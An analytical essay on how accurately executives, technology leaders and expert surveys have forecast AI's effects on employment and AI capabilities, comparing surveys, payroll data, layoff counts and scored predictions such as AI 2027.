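Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta run a quarterly survey of American finance chiefs. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) uses responses from that survey and a supplementary sample, covering 734 executives questioned around the end of 2025. The questions were about a single year, so the answers are easier to test than a three-year forecast.

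The executives reported almost no effect of AI on employment in 2025. For 2026 they expected AI to cut employment by just under 0.4%, or about 502,000 jobs after Baslandze and colleagues weighted the answers to match the American economy. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 262,000 to 741,000 jobs, and it reflects only sampling error, not the chance that executives misjudge their own plans. Finance and high-skill services account for about three quarters of the expected losses. Companies with at least 500 workers expected to cut 0.7% of their jobs, while smaller companies expected to grow very slightly.

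The finance chiefs also expected clerical work's share of their workforce to fall by more than two percentage points by 2028. They described AI as replacing office and administrative work about twice as often as improving it. For managers and engineers, they mentioned improvement at least seven times as often as replacement. Executives now have better software than Leontief and Duchin had, but that earlier forecast about clerical work failed, which is a reason to be careful with the dates.

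Executives may have trouble judging AI's effects even after the fact. When asked directly, they said AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025, but the same executives' estimates of its effects on revenue and number of employees imply a gain of only 0.6%. Baslandze and colleagues think the difference reflects benefits that take time to reach revenue, because the directly reported gain for 2025 is close to the gain implied by the revenue and employment estimates for 2026. But the 2026 figure was a forecast, so it cannot confirm this explanation, and executives may instead have overestimated the benefits of a tool they had just bought.

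### Why polls of executives disagree

In October 2026 the accounting firm Deloitte published a poll in which 52% of British finance chiefs expected to cut headcount because of AI. The Straits Times' *AI to cut headcount at more than half of British firms* (2026) describes large businesses as ready to replace staff over the next year. In the earlier winter wave of *Firm Data on AI*, only about a quarter of British executives expected any reduction over the next three years.

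The two results are less contradictory than they seem. Deloitte's poll came several months later and covered large businesses, and larger firms expected deeper cuts in both the British and the American surveys. Most importantly, the share of firms planning cuts doesn't measure how many jobs they plan to cut. If 52 of 100 firms each plan to cut one job in a thousand and the rest plan no change, total employment falls by about 0.05%.

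Baslandze and colleagues' survey shows the effect of question wording within a single sample. Asked which roles AI would replace, 44% of the finance chiefs described at least some replacement, but the expected cut in employment was below 0.4%. Economists close to the data have also described it differently. A summary from the Atlanta Fed (2026) reported little evidence that firms expected AI to reduce employment in the near term, while the later paper describes small expected declines.

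Asking firms about hiring would give a different number from asking about headcount, because a firm can hire fewer people and still keep its headcount steady if fewer of its staff leave. In March 2026 the Atlanta Fed asked firms how AI would affect their hiring of workers with and without degrees over the next 12 months.

Even a count of firms using AI can vary with how a survey words its questions and weights its responses. The US Census Bureau put the share of American businesses using AI at about 18% in late 2025, the World Bank's enterprise survey put it at 43%, and *Firm Data on AI* put it at 78%. The Census Bureau asks about use in the previous two weeks and counts all businesses equally, regardless of size. *Firm Data on AI* offers a list of technologies, including robots and image processing, and gives more weight to American firms with more employees.

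Questions about job losses across the whole economy are also harder to answer because respondents have to guess about firms they know nothing about. In 2026, results from polls on this subject by the consultancy EY-Parthenon and the non-profit JUST Capital moved in opposite directions. Differences in wording, respondents or timing could produce such a result even if business leaders' opinions hadn't changed. Pollsters may ask in one survey whether AI will eliminate jobs and in another whether it will eliminate more than it creates, and a person can consistently answer yes to the first and no to the second. The mix of respondents can change between rounds, and a poll in the week of a large layoff announcement may get gloomier answers than one a month earlier. To measure a change in opinion, a pollster has to repeat the same question to the same kind of people.

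### Whether "no effect" means no effect

All of these comparisons depend on what firms say has already happened. The US Census Bureau surveys hundreds of thousands of businesses and has twice asked how AI affected their employment in the previous six months. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) compares the results. In early 2024, 2.8% reported an increase, 2.6% a decrease and 94.6% no change. Two years later the figures were 2.3%, 2.0% and 95.7%, although far more firms were using AI by then.

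These answers support what executives said in the central-bank surveys, but they are not very reliable. In the first round, slightly more than 5% of firms reported an effect on employment when only about 5% used AI. Unless AI had changed employment at nearly every firm that used it, some of those answers must have been mistakes or guesses.

Payroll records provide a check that does not depend on opinion. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) used monthly wage payments to compare employment at Danish firms that first used AI in 2023 with each firm's earlier path. By late 2025, employment at these firms had fallen 11% further below its earlier path than employment at non-adopters. The whole gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff. These firms had hired fewer people, especially in occupations exposed to AI, but had not laid off more.

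An 11% shortfall is hard to reconcile with almost all executives reporting no effect. Executives who leave a vacancy open may not think of AI as the cause, or AI may not have been the cause. Firms that adopted it in 2023 were unusually early, and something else about them, such as a slump among their customers after the pandemic, might have slowed their hiring. Bonin and colleagues also find that the shrinking firms employ too few people to affect Danish employment as a whole, so the executives' answers could be wrong for some firms but about right on average.

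The Danish result also differs from the American forecasts on company size. American finance chiefs expected cuts at large companies and slight growth at small ones, whereas in Denmark the small adopters shrank and the large ones did not. The countries and firms are different, but if later American records showed the Danish pattern, they would cast doubt on the forecasts.

### Own firm or whole economy, one year or five

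Yotzov and colleagues argue that executives know their own part of the economy, even though nobody knows enough to predict AI's effects in every part. They support this by testing ordinary business forecasts. Each quarter, executives predict their firm's sales and employment growth for the next year, and a year later the researchers compare the predictions with the results. Across about 41,000 employment forecasts, each extra percentage point of expected growth was associated with 0.47 points of extra actual growth. For sales, the figure was 0.49 across about 36,000 forecasts.

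Yotzov and colleagues call these forecasts accurate, which overstates how good they are. If one firm's executives forecast 10% growth and another's forecast none, the first firm will on average grow by only 4.7 percentage points more. The forecasts do contain information, since useless ones would give a figure near zero. But they either exaggerate the differences between firms' prospects by about a factor of two or include a lot of noise. The published charts also show averages for groups of firms, which hide how far individual executives missed.

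A second check compares the surveys with national statistics. Average employment growth in the American and British samples has followed official figures through the pandemic and the recovery. However, the researchers first adjusted the survey figures to have the same average and spread as the official ones, so the comparison can show whether the survey figures rise and fall at the right times but not whether they are too high or too low.

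In an appendix to their study, Baslandze and colleagues test the CFO survey's past forecasts of revenue, prices, wages and unit costs. They average the answers in each of 14 sectors for each year from 2022 to 2025 and find that the forecasts were close to what the same firms later reported. This is encouraging for revenue and costs, but the test doesn't cover employment. Averaging also removes most individual errors, and inflation moved many of these figures together. The CFOs had missed the strong recovery in sales in 2021, when conditions changed abruptly, and a sudden change in what AI can do would test their forecasts in a similar way.

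None of these checks covers the effect of AI, which executives cannot look up in their firm's records. Accurate forecasts of total employment are therefore only limited evidence that executives can predict how much AI will change it.

Executives probably forecast their own firms better than the economy. Their one-year forecasts for their own firms have passed a modest test, while polls about the whole economy have no comparable record. But adding up accurate forecasts from existing firms would still not give an accurate forecast for the economy. Suppose every company that employs lease checkers correctly predicts cutting 5% of those jobs, and former employees then open new firms that offer cheaper checks. The surveys would miss every job at the new firms, as well as jobs in other industries where tenants spend the money they save. Yotzov and colleagues acknowledge both gaps and note that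 Americans have been starting businesses at a much higher rate since 2021 than before the pandemic.

There is weaker evidence that forecasts are more accurate over shorter periods. One-year forecasts of sales and employment were fairly accurate, while the Forum's four-year forecast of machine hours was less accurate than assuming no change. These forecasts also differ in subject, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of length. Next year's headcount is also easier to predict roughly, because most of next year's employees already work at the firm. The finance chiefs' forecast for 2026 will be the first fair test of a one-year forecast about AI and jobs, if the survey repeats its question about the past year. The three-year forecasts from *Firm Data on AI* can be checked in the winter of 2028–29.

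## Public predictions by technology leaders

Technology leaders make their forecasts on stage and in interviews, and the public mostly hears the boldest ones, whereas surveys of executives count every answer. Taylor scored a dozen forecasts about 2025 in *2025 in AI predictions* and found that most overestimated AI. She adds that people who make notable short-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive results. Reassuring forecasts attract less notice. For example, Goldman Sachs's chief executive, David Solomon, has argued since at least late 2025 that fears of mass job losses are overblown, as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back*.

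Famous cases cannot show how often technology leaders are right. Measuring that requires a fuller list of forecasts, such as the 18 months of AI forecasts scored by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Single cases are better for finding out whether a failed forecast was wrong about the machine, its adoption or its effect on jobs.

### Hinton on radiologists

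In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. He was predicting what the technology could do by 2021, or 2026 at the latest, but his career advice also assumed that radiology jobs would disappear.

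By 2021 software could match specialists on some narrow tasks, such as finding signs of cancer in mammograms, but no product could read the full range of scans. Hospitals kept hiring radiologists, and the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had a radiology staff about 55% bigger in 2025 than in 2016. Rogelberg cites Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, who notes that the number of radiologists has held steady or risen as AI has spread. Besides reading scans, radiologists advise other doctors, choose the right scan for a patient and take tissue samples. An ageing population also needs more scans.

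Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was worse than his forecast, because an American who entered medical school in 2016 could not have qualified as a radiologist before about 2025, and would then have found employers short of staff. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (Bolt, 2026), an article for the conservative website Townhall, reports that he went further and conceded that his prediction about jobs was wrong.

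### Musk on self-driving cars

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said in December 2015 that cars would have complete autonomy in about two years. In April 2019 he told investors that "next year for sure" Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road. Tesla had none in 2020 and first carried paying passengers in June 2025, in a small fleet in Austin with an employee in each car to monitor it.

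The technology was possible, since Tesla's rival Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. But Musk was more than four years early about his own company's product, even though he had better information about it than almost anyone.

In 2017 Musk also warned that self-driving vehicles would quickly disrupt the lives of people who drive for a living. The number of heavy-truck drivers in the United States rose from about 1.7 million in 2016 to about 2 million in 2023, but hardly any driverless trucks were on the road, so this growth does not show how they affect employment. The outcome of Hinton's forecast provides some evidence about automation's effect on jobs, because hospitals did buy image-reading software and still needed more radiologists.

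Musk has since made similar forecasts about AI in general. In 2024 he predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which Taylor scored as mostly false. In 2025 he said that digital superintelligence, which he defined as "smarter than any human at anything", might arrive that year and, if not, would arrive "next year for sure", a phrase he had earlier used about robotaxis.

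### Amodei on 90% of code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest. Taylor scores the forecast as false "in the relevant sense" and rejects the number of lines of code as a measure.

Amodei did not say whose code his forecast covered. It clearly failed for the world's software companies as a whole. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions that September, a year after the deadline. The filing shows that the forecast had come true at Anthropic by then, but not when. Amodei said in October 2025 that it was already true at Anthropic and at some other companies.

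The share of code that AI writes is also a poor guide to job losses. Suppose a team writes 100 lines a day by hand, and an AI system then adds 900 a day that nobody would otherwise have written. AI now writes 90% of the code, but the team writes as much as before and no one has been displaced. Even if AI wrote all the code, the team would still have to decide what to build and check that it worked. Amodei expected programmers to keep doing such work for a time.

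### Amodei on half of entry-level office jobs

Two months later, Amodei made his best-known employment forecast. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that he said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, which means between May 2026 and May 2030.

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei restated the forecast with a different verb. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes this version. Journalists have changed the forecast further. *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative* (Mousicos, 2026) applies it to every white-collar job.

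| Date | Version | What AI would do | To which jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Amodei, as reported by Axios | Could wipe out | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs |
| January 2026 | Amodei's essay | Will disrupt | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs |
| May 2026 | Rogelberg | Could eliminate | Half of white-collar jobs |
| June 2026 | Mousicos | Could wipe out | All white-collar jobs |

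The change from "wipe out" to "disrupt" matters because AI can disrupt a job by changing most of its tasks while the same person keeps it. The essay also gives a period of one to five years, and if that period starts from the essay's date, the final deadline moves to January 2031.

Official statistics have no category for entry-level white-collar jobs, so there is no clear way to judge that part of the forecast. The nearest figure is an 11% fall in employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in exposed jobs at ADP's clients, which is far less than half. Unemployment is easier to check, and was 4% in November 2026, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). In a labour force of about 170 million, a 10% rate would mean 17 million unemployed, about 10 million more than now.

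Eighteen months without a rise in unemployment is weak evidence about the rest of the period. For example, an analyst in May 2025 might have given a 50% chance that unemployment would reach 10% within the window, spread evenly over its 48 months. Six of those months have passed, which removes 6.25 percentage points and leaves 43.75. The chance that it would not have happened by now was 93.75%, so the updated probability is 43.75 / 93.75, or about 47%. A forecaster who expected a gradual rise should lower the number more, because the early stages would already be visible. The Axios article describes companies replacing workers "almost overnight", which makes the forecast hard to refute before 2030.

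In July 2026, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, made a more cautious forecast. He did not expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment within a year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*). He found no relative rise in unemployment among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude. He attributes this to AI's abilities being uneven: every occupation in O*NET includes tasks that people do not use Claude for, and complex work still needs someone to direct the system and catch its errors. Lichtenberg thinks this undermines the size and timing of Amodei's forecast, but both forecasters could be right, McCrory about mid-2027 and Amodei about 2030.

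Taylor's collection includes a much more specific forecast on the same subject. In 2025 Guive Assadi gave a less than 30% chance that US unemployment would stay above 10% for a six-month span within the next five years, though "less than 30%" is still a range.

### Altman's admission

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an Australian banking conference in May 2026 that he had been "pretty wrong" about AI's economic impact. He had expected it to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then. TechRadar's *'I'm delighted to be wrong about this'* reports that he thought OpenAI had been "roughly right" about many of its technological predictions.

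His public forecast was too vague to score. In June 2025 he said that "a lot of jobs will go away", without giving a number or a date, and added that people had always been good at finding new things to do. His later admission is mainly evidence of what he had privately expected.

When GPT-4 appeared in 2023, Sam Altman expected rapid disruption, especially of the software business. Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI* quotes him as saying that the economy "just has so much inertia", because people keep buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same way. By this explanation, he overestimated how quickly people would adopt AI. He also described letting AI answer his messages, then going back to writing them himself because he cared about dealing with people. One chief executive's experience is weak evidence about office work in general,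 but it shows that someone may choose not to use a capable tool.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, forecast in February 2026 that AI would fully automate the tasks of white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. Mousicos reports that in June he said he expected AI to help people complete tasks, not replace their roles. The distinction between tasks and roles is a fair clarification, but helping with tasks is still less than the full automation he forecast. Readers can check the original forecast in August 2027, when the 18 months end.

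### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Many news reports test such forecasts against a monthly count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that helps dismissed workers find jobs. The firm totals the job cuts employers announce by the reasons they give. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) reports that employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025, and for 214,218 since 2023.

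The monthly figures swing too widely to reflect changes in what AI can do. Employers cited AI for about 16,000 job cuts a month from January to July 2026, about 2,900 a month from August to October, and 20,992 in November. A few large announcements probably explain most of the movement. In November, for example, the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble gave AI as one reason for a plan to cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply jobs by 2030. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, shows that announced cuts in Ohio, where the company has its headquarters, rose from 1,380 in November 2025 to 15,790 a year later.

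A plan for 2030 also enters the count years before most of the jobs would go. CME Group, which runs financial exchanges, warns that the count does not separate short-term from long-term plans, or layoffs from jobs that employers leave unfilled when people quit. Some announced cuts never happen.

American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in a typical month, and the cuts they publicly attribute to AI come to less than 1% of that total. The count excludes hiring that never takes place, which is where the payroll studies found the largest effect.

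Announced job cuts for all reasons fell by 41% in 2026, but this decline is poor evidence on whether AI is only a new label for layoffs that would have happened anyway. More than half of the fall came from government, where cuts dropped by 92% after an exceptionally high 2025. Technology companies announced 16% more cuts than the year before.

Employers have reasons to overstate AI's role in job cuts. Investors may prefer a company that seems to be modernising to one that hired too many people or is losing customers. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) argues that a plan that doesn't specify the work AI will change closely resembles ordinary cost cutting. It quotes Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market data firm Lightcast, who does not see evidence in the data that AI is replacing workers en masse.

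Companies also have reasons to deny AI's role in job cuts. The 2025 Axios article, based on conversations with scores of chief executives, describes many as afraid to discuss replacing people with AI, even while they privately hold back job listings to see what it can do. Citing AI can frighten the remaining staff and attract politicians' attention. New York State added a question about automation to its mass-layoff notices in March 2025, and in the first months no employer answered yes. A company can therefore describe the same cuts to investors as progress and to a regulator as ordinary restructuring. The Challenger count is a useful record of what employers say, but the announcements do not contain the information needed to adjust it for these opposite incentives.

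### Why the tone softened in mid-2026

Several leaders sounded calmer within a few weeks of one another. On 5 May 2026, Amodei said that if AI automates 90% of a job, people do the other 10%, which expands to fill their time and makes them about ten times as productive. He cited the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Altman's admission came three weeks later.

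Altman's explanation, new evidence, is plausible. Three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, national figures still showed no collapse in office employment. But they had not shown one a year earlier either, so the evidence better explains why the leaders might have changed their minds than why they did so in the same month.

Commercial interest fits the timing more closely, since both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. It is less clear whether that interest favors alarm or reassurance. Predictions of mass replacement can worry regulators and customers, but they also advertise a product that could take over a large part of the world's wage bill, which is why critics had called the original warnings hype. The same wish to sell is an odd explanation for both the alarm and the reassurance, unless the audience changed in between.

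Public hostility had been growing too. In March, a Fortune (2026) article argued that AI executives had created the fear themselves by overhyping their products while making people anxious about their economic future. In August, Fortune (2026) quoted Amodei calling the public's negative view of AI "a crisis of trust" that no marketing campaign would undo. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) leaves open whether Amodei had learned something new or wanted to limit the political damage from his warnings during a lawsuit involving the Pentagon.

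Amodei's views may have changed less than the headlines suggest. In the same conversation in May, he said AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and could therefore cause big disruption. In June he wrote that large and lasting job losses might be an intrinsic property of the technology, and he proposed taxes on "relevant companies" to pay for a basic income. Publishing this after Anthropic had announced its move towards a share sale is hard to reconcile with a simple wish to calm investors. telecomlive.in's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, who keeps warning AI will wipe millions* also quotes him as having "the same order of concern" as before, although that interview may date from just before his softer remarks.

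New evidence probably explains much of Altman's change of view, because he named a specific expectation that had failed. Hostility and the coming share sale may have made him more willing to say so publicly. Outsiders cannot tell how much each factor mattered, but they can still score the forecasts.

### Warnings that people act on

In June 2026, Amodei wrote in reply to his critics that he was not trying to be a "prophet of doom" but wanted policymakers and companies to have "the best chance to adapt and respond" (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself*). He had given a similar reason in 2025, before the forecast ran into trouble, when he told Axios that "the first step is warn".

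A warning can make itself false if people heed it. The sociologist Robert Merton called this a suicidal prophecy in 1948. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance of mass layoffs if nobody acts, a 60% chance that a public warning leads to action, and that action would cut the risk by two thirds. Once she publishes the warning, the chance of mass layoffs is 50% × (1 − 0.6 × 2/3) = 30%. She could honestly give either figure, since 50% is the risk if nobody acts and 30% includes the warning's expected effect. If the layoffs never come, 50% gets a worse Brier score (0.25) than 30% (0.09), even though the warning did what she wanted.

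The defence could excuse any failed forecast, so it needs evidence that somebody acted in time and on a sufficient scale. There is little sign of this for Amodei's forecast so far. In June 2026, a year after the warning, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* was still proposing wage insurance, training grants and incentives to retain workers. Amodei himself wrote that early policy action on AI was at least a year behind the technology. Proposals that governments had not adopted cannot explain why unemployment stayed low. The American rate has been below 5%, the starting point of the mildest scenario in Anthropic's paper, since September 2021, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

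People's responses to a warning can also make it come true. If medical students had followed Hinton's advice, the United States would now have fewer radiologists even if the software worked badly, and a careless analyst would have credited him with a correct forecast. Employers who stop hiring juniors because they expect AI to do the work could likewise fulfill a forecast of fewer junior jobs, although employers in the experiment that Frank and colleagues cite did not change their hiring plans. Forecasters who want to warn people and still have their accuracy scored can publish two numbers, one for the outcome if nobody acts and one for the outcome if a named policy takes effect by a given date.

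## Expert forecasts of what AI would be able to do

Chief executives choose what to predict and how vaguely to word it. Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments instead ask hundreds of people the same questions, with the wording fixed in advance, so anyone can later count the overestimates and underestimates. Most of these questions are about what AI will be able to do, and the forecast dates for several sets have now passed.

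### The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Of the 1,634 contacted, 352 answered in May and June 2016. The main questions covered 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Respondents estimated when each would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded labs could do it within a year if it chose to. The paper fitted a probability curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and reported the year in which the average probability reached 50%.

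The respondents expected AI to outperform people at translation by 2024, high-school essays by 2026, truck driving by 2027, retail work by 2031 and surgery by 2053. They gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within 45 years, though rewording the question moved that date by decades. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected this milestone in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. Neither seniority nor citation counts predicted how soon a respondent expected it.

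Levermore (2023) judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened by February 2023, while the experts' probabilities implied about nine. He calculated a Brier score of 0.21 for the forecasts. The score would have worsened to 0.27 if all the experts' waiting times had been multiplied by 1.5, and to 0.29 if they had been divided by 1.5, so the experts had judged the overall pace well.

The experts were less good at predicting which milestones would come first. Of the eight milestones they gave at least an even chance of happening by then, four had happened, compared with six of the other 24. A forecaster who expected nine of the 32 milestones to happen but didn't know which, and so gave each a 28% chance, would have scored 0.22. Levermore suspects that his method was unfair to the experts, because it rounds a forecast down to the last probability they had stated. But drawing a straight line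 between their stated probabilities instead also gives them a score of about 0.22.

In the ten years since the survey, the picture has changed most in mathematics. The table combines the survey's dates with later events. The dates for milestones met by 2023 come from *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander's comparison of the 2016 survey with a 2022 repeat.

| Milestone | Year with a 50% chance | What happened |
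|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | Met in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Not met by early 2023 |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 2024 | Met in 2022 |
| Write code for simple algorithms | 2024 | Met in 2021 |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | Not met by early 2023, but met since for most major languages |
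| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | Met in 2023 |
| Drive a truck | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | Met by 2026, as AI now solves far harder problems |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | Largely met in 2026 |

The last milestone also requires AI to come up with the theorems, which is more than solving problems people have posed. Even so, the experts' forecast for the proofs was about three decades too late. Their forecasts were also too late for text and code, and too early for several games and for robotics. The scarcity of driverless trucks does not settle whether the truck-driving forecast was wrong, because the experts were asked when machines could do the job better and more cheaply, not when haulage companies would buy them.

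The 2022 repeat of the survey casts doubt on how much the first panel knew. Grace's team asked the same questions of about 740 researchers, most of them new to the survey. Alexander reports that their median date for the poker milestone was 2027, eight years after a program had reached it. ChatGPT appeared three months after the survey and met five other milestones, which the respondents had placed four to ten years away. Alexander suspects that many experts judge by how hard a task sounds, and put a moderately hard one five to ten years off whatever year they are asked. Between the two surveys, the typical forecast date moved three years later. If Alexander is right, the first panel did well partly because progress happened to match these habitual guesses.

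### Tournaments on benchmark scores

Later forecasters mostly predicted scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems for AI systems. Benchmarks make it much easier to specify how a forecast will be judged. In an early tournament, from December 2018 to December 2019, the forecasting website Metaculus and the AI Index, a project that collects data on AI progress, posed 100 questions and received 2,700 predictions. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports an average Brier score of 0.146 for the questions that had resolved. This is a good score (lower is better), but many questions were still open.

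Forecasters did much worse once language models began to improve quickly. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt paid for a contest in which forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted scores on four benchmarks, including MATH, a set of competition math problems, and MMLU, a set of exam questions in dozens of subjects. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), he recalls that the results after the first year were much higher than the forecasters had thought likely. Scores fell short of the forecasts on only one benchmark, which measured how well image-recognition systems resist deliberate attempts to fool them. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were the best calibrated in the second round, and the Hypermind forecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin.

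The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran a larger test from June to October 2022. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and biology. Of its 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group had given to what AI went on to achieve:

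| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these probabilities are scored as yes-or-no forecasts, the superforecasters get a Brier score of 0.82 and the experts get 0.58. All four misses came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one large misjudgement than to four separate ones.

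Superforecasters and experts both overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Their forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air were at least 30 times the actual amount. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than a sample of the educated public.

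The typical participant could not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, which favours simple rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

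### One-year forecasts for 2025

The website AI Digest surveyed 421 people around the start of 2025 about where AI would stand at the end of the year. They were mostly junior AI professionals and had unusually high expectations. Half thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared their median forecasts with the results.

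| Measure | Starting value | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, small software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking-contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
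| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were mostly close, and two were almost exact. But the FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast before the announcement was roughly 30% below the final result, and the median after it was about 10% too high. These errors largely cancelled out in the combined figure.

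The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The survey gave a starting figure that was several months old, and the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But even tripling the true figure gives only $19.2 billion, and tripling was at the upper end of what most respondents seem to have expected. About a third of the respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The share of ranges that contained it was between 70% and 87% for the five benchmarks, but only 58% for revenue.

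Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose, so the median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. Many respondents had doubted that AI could give amateurs meaningful help in making a biological weapon.

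### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025 a small group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario with quantitative predictions in which AI takes over coding and then AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario with events up to the end of 2025. They estimated how fast each measure had moved relative to the scenario and put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace.

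For example, the scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-Bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. But OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

The overall figure depends on how the graders combine such results. They averaged within categories first, which gave 58% to 66%. A plain average of the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* explains in a footnote that seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule but is weak evidence of what the models can do. This is a sensible reason for the lower figure, though the forecasters chose both the list and the weights.

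*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. The new estimate excluded the oldest predictions, including the missed benchmark scores for mid-2025, which may explain part of the rise. The update also conceded some failures outside the benchmarks. The scenario had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the update reported no sign of this.

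Three months later the forecasters concluded that the world was ahead of their scenario on one central measure. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that perhaps 80% of the speed-up came from AI itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, a level their scenario did not reach until five months later. In August even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this below 4%. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3, so the five-month gap could be much smaller or larger. All the forecasters now think that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down.

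*AI 2027* predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred on most of its measures, but it was much closer than most experts' forecasts. Its writers moved their own expected dates later during 2025 and then, mainly because of METR's report, abruptly earlier in November 2026.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and Todd's comparison

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has questioned the same experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month since mid-2025, whereas most surveys question people once. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports the first answers from the panel's 339 experts. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, about four times the share at the time. Nearly all the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were saying about superintelligence.

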